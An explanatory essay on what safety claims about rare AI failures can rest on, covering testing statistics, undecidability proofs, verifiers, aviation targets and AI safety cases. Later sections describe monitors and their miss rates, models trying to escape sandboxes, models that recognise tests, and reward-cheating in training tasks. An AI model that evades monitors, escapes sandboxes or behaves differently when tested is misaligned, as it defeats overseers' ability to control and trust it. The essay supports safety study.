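The forecast loss rewards predictability. It is zero for a model whose worst prompt causes a failure 90% of the time, as long as the forecast is also 90%. Such a model is dangerous, but its developer knows this before releasing it. A model with a worst case of 1% and a forecast of one in a million is safer but has a much higher loss. Any reduction in failures comes from the mask, from the constraint on rising scores, or from the fact that lowering a few extreme scores is often the easiest way to straighten a tail.

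The size of this reduction therefore depends heavily on the method. In the stricter password game, the original method lowered the highest leak probability by 44.5 orders of magnitude, and the minimal-change variant lowered it by 2.6. On the WildChat prompts, the minimal-change variant made the worst prompt in each new set about 50 times less likely to produce an offensive first word. But each of the 40 sets also contained at least one prompt that became riskier, by a factor of about ten in the worst case.

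## What safety claims about rare failures can rest on

After training and testing a system, its developer has to decide what to claim about its safety. Suppose the system is an assistant that pays household bills, and a failure is a payment to an account the customer hasn't approved. The developer expects ten billion uses and wants at most one failure on average, so the probability of failure per use, p, has to be at most 10^-10. The developer could make four kinds of claim, each needing different evidence.

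| Claim | What limits it | What would get past the limit |
|---|---|---|
| No failure occurred in n tests | It covers only those n inputs | Independent draws from D and a reliable detector, which together give p < 3/n |
| p is below q on distribution D | It takes about 3/q clean tests, or a calculation that may be too slow or impossible | Knowledge of the system's structure or of its tail |
| p is below q in deployment | Failing inputs may be more common in use than under D | A limit on how much more common they can become |
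| This failure cannot happen | No method can settle this for every system | A design that is simple enough to check, and a correct description of the failure and the world |

If a system handles a million simulated bills without a wrong payment, the rule of three puts p below 3 × 10^-6 with 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 10^-10 takes 30 billion tests without a failure, or three for every planned use. At a cent per test, that would cost $300 million. The developer also has to choose the system before testing it. Suppose 20 versions all have a p of 3 × 10^-6, and the developer tests each on a million bills. Each version has only a 5% chance of making no wrong payments, but there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 makes none. If the developer then releases that version and reports its record, the 95% confidence no longer applies.

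Knowledge of the system's structure can support a claim about p on the simulated bills with far fewer tests, and stricter targets are then only slightly harder to meet. In the Gaussian smoothness bound, tightening the target from 10^-9 to 10^-10 raises the required distance between the mean score and the failure threshold only from 6.4Ls to 6.8Ls, whereas random testing would need ten times as many tests. The bound depends on its assumptions, though, and ordinary tests provide little evidence about whether those hold far out in the tail.

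Real bills include forged invoices from people who want to fool the assistant. If successful forgeries are 1,000 times more common in use than in the simulation, p on the simulated bills has to be below 10^-13, which takes 30 trillion tests without a failure to show. Early users can supply real inputs instead, which reveals failures that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways that existing evaluations had not captured. The company paused access and used the failures to build new evaluations. But even ten billion real uses without a failure would be consistent with an average of three failures in the next ten billion.

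A claim that a failure cannot happen doesn't depend on the input distribution, because p is then 0 for all of them. The developer could put a simple program between the assistant and the bank to block payments to any account not on the customer's approved list. If that program is correct and the assistant has no other way to pay, the target is met whatever the assistant does. Some researchers have argued that guarantees of this kind are impossible for advanced AI.

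### The argument from undecidability

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues imagine a procedure called Harm that determines, for any program and input, whether running the program would harm people (*Superintelligence cannot be contained*, 2016; journal version 2021). They then write a program that runs an arbitrary program T and does harm if T finishes, like the agent in the halting examples with k = 0. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist.

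Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy blocks its actions whenever there is reason to predict harm and allows them otherwise. Such a strategy would need Harm, an algorithm that determines whether the machine will do harm. They assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program, and that its input, the state of the world, could include any program. On these assumptions, even for one fixed machine, no algorithm can determine for every state of the world whether that machine will do harm.

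Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, prove a similar result about alignment. They assume that developers have a judge, a function that takes an input and an output and returns whether the output is acceptable. Even with this function, no algorithm can determine for every AI model whether the judge would accept all its outputs. Their informal proof takes any proposed algorithm and uses a model that contains its code and runs it on the model itself. If the algorithm classes the model as aligned, the model produces an unacceptable output, and if not, it produces only acceptable ones, so the algorithm is wrong either way.

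The 2026 paper *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* concludes from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently powerful AI model will behave unpredictably.

### From every system to one system

These theorems show that every general checking method fails on some system. They do not show that there is a single system on which every method fails, let alone that the bill-paying assistant is one.

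For any fixed, consistent set of axioms that can describe programs, some programs never halt but the axioms can't prove it. Otherwise an algorithm could solve the halting problem by running each program while searching for a proof that it never halts. Some harmless systems may therefore have no proof that they are harmless, but a developer who wants a proof doesn't have to build one of those systems.

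An example from Alfonseca and colleagues shows that hard individual cases of an undecidable problem can be settled. Among simple Turing machines with a given number of states, a busy beaver is one that prints the most symbols before it halts. No algorithm can identify busy beavers for every number of states. The best five-state machine known in 2016 ran for 47,176,870 steps, and Alfonseca and colleagues noted that about 40 others seemed to run forever, though nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the remaining five-state cases and confirmed that the best known machine was a busy beaver.

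To ensure that T does no harm before it finishes, the containment theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues assumes that a program running in isolation cannot affect the outside world. Under this assumption, isolation contains every program. The theorem shows that no algorithm can block all harmful actions while allowing all harmless ones. It doesn't cover controls that also block some harmless actions, such as the approved list, which stops legitimate payments to new accounts.

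Alfonseca and colleagues have a better objection, which is practical. A completely isolated machine provides no benefits, and they think restricted programs would be too limited to help with problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change, which seem to require general programming languages, powerful sensors and the state of the world as input. They may be right, but this is a prediction about usefulness, not a theorem. Using a general language doesn't by itself rule out proofs about particular programs. In 2009 researchers proved that seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code in the general-purpose language C, does what its specification requires.

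We can sometimes also be certain about one action even when a system's behaviour is generally unpredictable. It may be impossible to predict what the assistant will write to a customer, but whether it can pay an unapproved account depends only on a short program that a person can read.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people use smartphones every day without any proof that the software is safe. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but they acknowledge that the theorem can't settle that question.

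### Building systems that a verifier can check

Linux, for example, uses a restricted design for eBPF programs, which are small programs that administrators can add to the core of the operating system. A mistake there could crash the whole machine, so a verifier first examines the paths that the program could take. It accepts the program only if it can establish that the program finishes and uses only permitted memory. If it reaches no conclusion after examining a million instructions, it rejects the program, even if the program is harmless, and the programmer has to write a simpler one.

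This verifier is meant to be sound, meaning it never accepts a bad program, but it is incomplete because it rejects some good ones. The undecidability theorems rule out a verifier that always gives a correct answer, but not one that sometimes returns "unknown". A verifier that always returned "unknown" would also be sound, so a verifier's practical value depends on how many useful systems it can approve.

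Melo and colleagues propose something similar for AI. Developers would first prove that each component and operation in a finite set has some property, then combine them only in ways that preserve it. For example, each layer of an ordinary neural network takes a fixed number of steps, so any finite stack of layers also finishes. Developers could build infinitely many systems this way, and all of them would have the property.

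Melo and colleagues also suggest running the judge on every output and returning a harmless default, which the judge accepts, whenever it rejects one. The system's final output then always passes the judge, provided the model always halts, but the default answers make the system less useful. The approved list works this way, and its judge only has to compare two account numbers. For most harms, the available judges are AI classifiers, and Melo and colleagues note that learned safeguards do not come with a guarantee. The failure probability then depends on how often the classifier misses a bad output.

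Loops can break the guarantee, because a language model that stops after a fixed number of tokens always halts, but an agent that calls it repeatedly may not. A judge that checks single outputs may also miss harm that builds up over many steps. Melo and colleagues therefore want a global step counter or an equivalent limit inside the model. They give 2^80 as an example of a tractable limit. A computer would take 38 million years to reach it at a billion steps a second, or two weeks at a billion billion steps a second.

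They also describe a reward that falls the longer an agent runs, so that stopping eventually becomes the best choice. This is weaker than a counter because it works only if the agent really maximises the reward. A counter in separate software can stop the agent whatever it is trying to do.

Melo and colleagues write that guaranteed halting makes a system's other properties decidable. This also requires a limit on the length of the input. For example, suppose a program takes a number n, runs another program P for n steps, and fails if P has halted by then. The program halts on every input, but it fails on some input if and only if P halts. No algorithm can therefore determine for every such program whether a failure is possible. With a fixed input length, as in their neural network example, checking every input would in principle show whether the system can fail.

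No verifier can yet handle a large language model, so the developer of the bill-paying assistant would probably prove something about the short program around the model instead. This works when a simple rule can recognise the failure at the point where the assistant acts, but not for failures such as bad medical advice, which no simple rule can distinguish from good advice.

### What a proof leaves out

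A proof covers only the specified failure. The approved list doesn't stop the assistant from paying the right account twice, or from persuading a customer to approve a fraudster's account. The second case isn't a failure by the developer's definition, even though the customer loses the money. Melo and colleagues describe a similar way to get around a judge, in which someone translates a forbidden request into one that the model accepts, then translates the answer back.

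Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019 after flight-control software responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The software met its requirements, so proving that it met them would not have prevented either crash.

A proof also relies on assumptions about the world. The seL4 proof assumed that the hardware worked correctly and that the compiler, which translates the code into machine instructions, made no mistakes. The proof about the payment program assumes that nobody has tampered with the approved list. If an attacker adds an account to the list in one use out of a billion and the assistant pays it, ten billion uses will produce about ten wrong payments. The claim that the failure cannot happen therefore depends on how often the assumptions fail in deployment, which is another small probability to estimate.

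The proof is still useful because protecting a list of account numbers from tampering is a familiar security problem. Engineers can inspect every program that can change the list, but they can't inspect a language model's response to every possible invoice.

### Numerical targets in aviation and industry

Regulators derived the aviation target of fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failures per flight hour from the historical accident rate. There had been roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of these accidents involved aircraft systems, so regulators allowed 10^-7 per hour for all the systems together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowed rate equally among them, which gave 10^-9 per hour for each.

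An AI developer would have to divide the budget in the same way. If the bill-paying assistant can fail in 100 different ways and the target covers them all, the average allowance for each is 10^-12. Random testing would take three trillion tests without a failure to show that one kind of failure, on its own, is within that allowance.

The safety standard IEC 61508 sets different targets depending on how often a system has to act. At the strictest level, a protection system that has to act no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, must fail on fewer than one in 10,000 demands. A system that works continuously must have fewer than 10^-8 dangerous failures per hour. Testers could demonstrate the shutdown target with about 30,000 demands without a failure, but demonstrating the continuous target would take 300 million failure-free hours, or 34,000 years on a single copy. If the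 assistant spends a minute on each bill, a p of 10^-10 is equivalent to 6 × 10^-9 failures per hour, which is within the range for the strictest level.

When a target failure rate is too low to verify by testing, engineers estimate the system's failure rate from its components. They measure how often hardware components fail, work out which combinations of failures would be catastrophic, and calculate the probability of those combinations. They also look for common causes of failure, such as a fire that destroys two backup systems at once, because overlooking them would make the calculated probability far too low.

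Software has no such failure rate, because it doesn't wear out. If it contains a mistake, it fails whenever an input triggers that mistake. The aviation standard DO-178C therefore prescribes how to develop and check software. For the most critical programs it sets 71 objectives, including tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Meeting them is good evidence of careful work, but it doesn't establish a failure probability and isn't meant to. Even in aviation, then, the numerical argument covers mainly hardware, while the argument for software rests on the quality of the engineering and a good record in service.

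### Safety cases for AI

A safety case combines different kinds of evidence in one argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes the same approach for the most advanced AI systems, and takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk. Neither definition sets a failure probability, so the people who write and review the case must decide how much risk is acceptable.

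The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also limits a safety case to a particular training or deployment context. When it began this work, it considered capability evaluations sufficient for some severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, because existing models could not cause them. This argument doesn't need an estimate of p, since a model that can't do something won't do it even once in ten billion uses. But the argument weakens as models become more capable, and it never applied to the bill-paying assistant, which has to be able to make payments and could therefore send one to the wrong account.

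Once a model is capable of causing harm, rare failures become a central problem for the argument that it is safe. Joshua Clymer, a researcher quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, says that thinking about safety cases draws attention to problems too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to occur in deployment. *Toward safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives an early sketch of an argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by secretly pursuing its own goals, but describes the sketch as still lacking details that a strong case would need.

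Developers' own standards are mostly qualitative. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with high capability in a dangerous area needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deployment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does quantify severe harm, as thousands of people killed or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. One such failure in ten billion uses would be far too many. If it caused $100 billion of damage, the average cost would be $10 per use, which is probably more than most uses of a chat model are worth.

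In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

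According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. They recommend checking training tasks for ways to cheat, attacking the sandboxes (isolated environments) that hold the models, storing records where nobody can alter them, and pausing a run automatically when a monitor detects a serious problem. They also recommend blocking thresholds for models that recognise when they are being tested. A model that recognises tests may behave differently in use, so such a threshold is a useful check on the evidence, but it doesn't limit p.

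In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thinks that following all the guidelines would be a large improvement but not a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about relying on a list of known risks, and he wants developers to treat an attempt at harmful behaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stops it.

Counting attempts would help especially with rare failures, because attempts are more common than successes. If safeguards stop all but one in 10,000 attempts, a failure probability of 10^-10 corresponds to an attempt rate of one in a million, which can be measured with a few million tests. The one-in-10,000 figure would still need separate evidence.

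OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company had added safety cases to its process by November. OpenAI relies on several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. During training it depends heavily on sandboxes and monitoring, because it can't yet fully rely on the models' alignment. It keeps frontier training runs off the live internet and has its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes. It concluded from the Hugging Face incident that sandboxes alone are not enough.

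Layers of safeguards can make failures much rarer, but it is still hard to show that a probability is very small. Suppose a model attempts a harmful action in one use out of 100,000, and a monitor misses one such action in 100,000. Then p is 10^-10. To confirm the monitor's miss rate, testers need about 300,000 harmful actions without a miss. Getting that many from ordinary use would take 30 billion uses, as many as testing the whole system directly. Testers can save time by provoking harmful actions, but they have to assume that the monitor catches natural ones just as reliably.

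The company's strongest models are a demanding test of a sandbox, but a failed escape attempt does not show how likely a later one is to succeed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* draws on ISO 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. Like DO-178C, this standard covers how people work and sets no failure rate for the finished system.

OpenAI has since proposed requiring all developers to show adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). For the first threshold, the criteria would focus on whether people can monitor the model. The thresholds would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Outsiders can't check the company's published perplexity values because they come from its internal code. Perplexity could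 help determine when a developer must provide evidence about safeguards, but it is calculated from an average over text, so two models with the same perplexity could have failure probabilities of 10^-4 and 10^-10.
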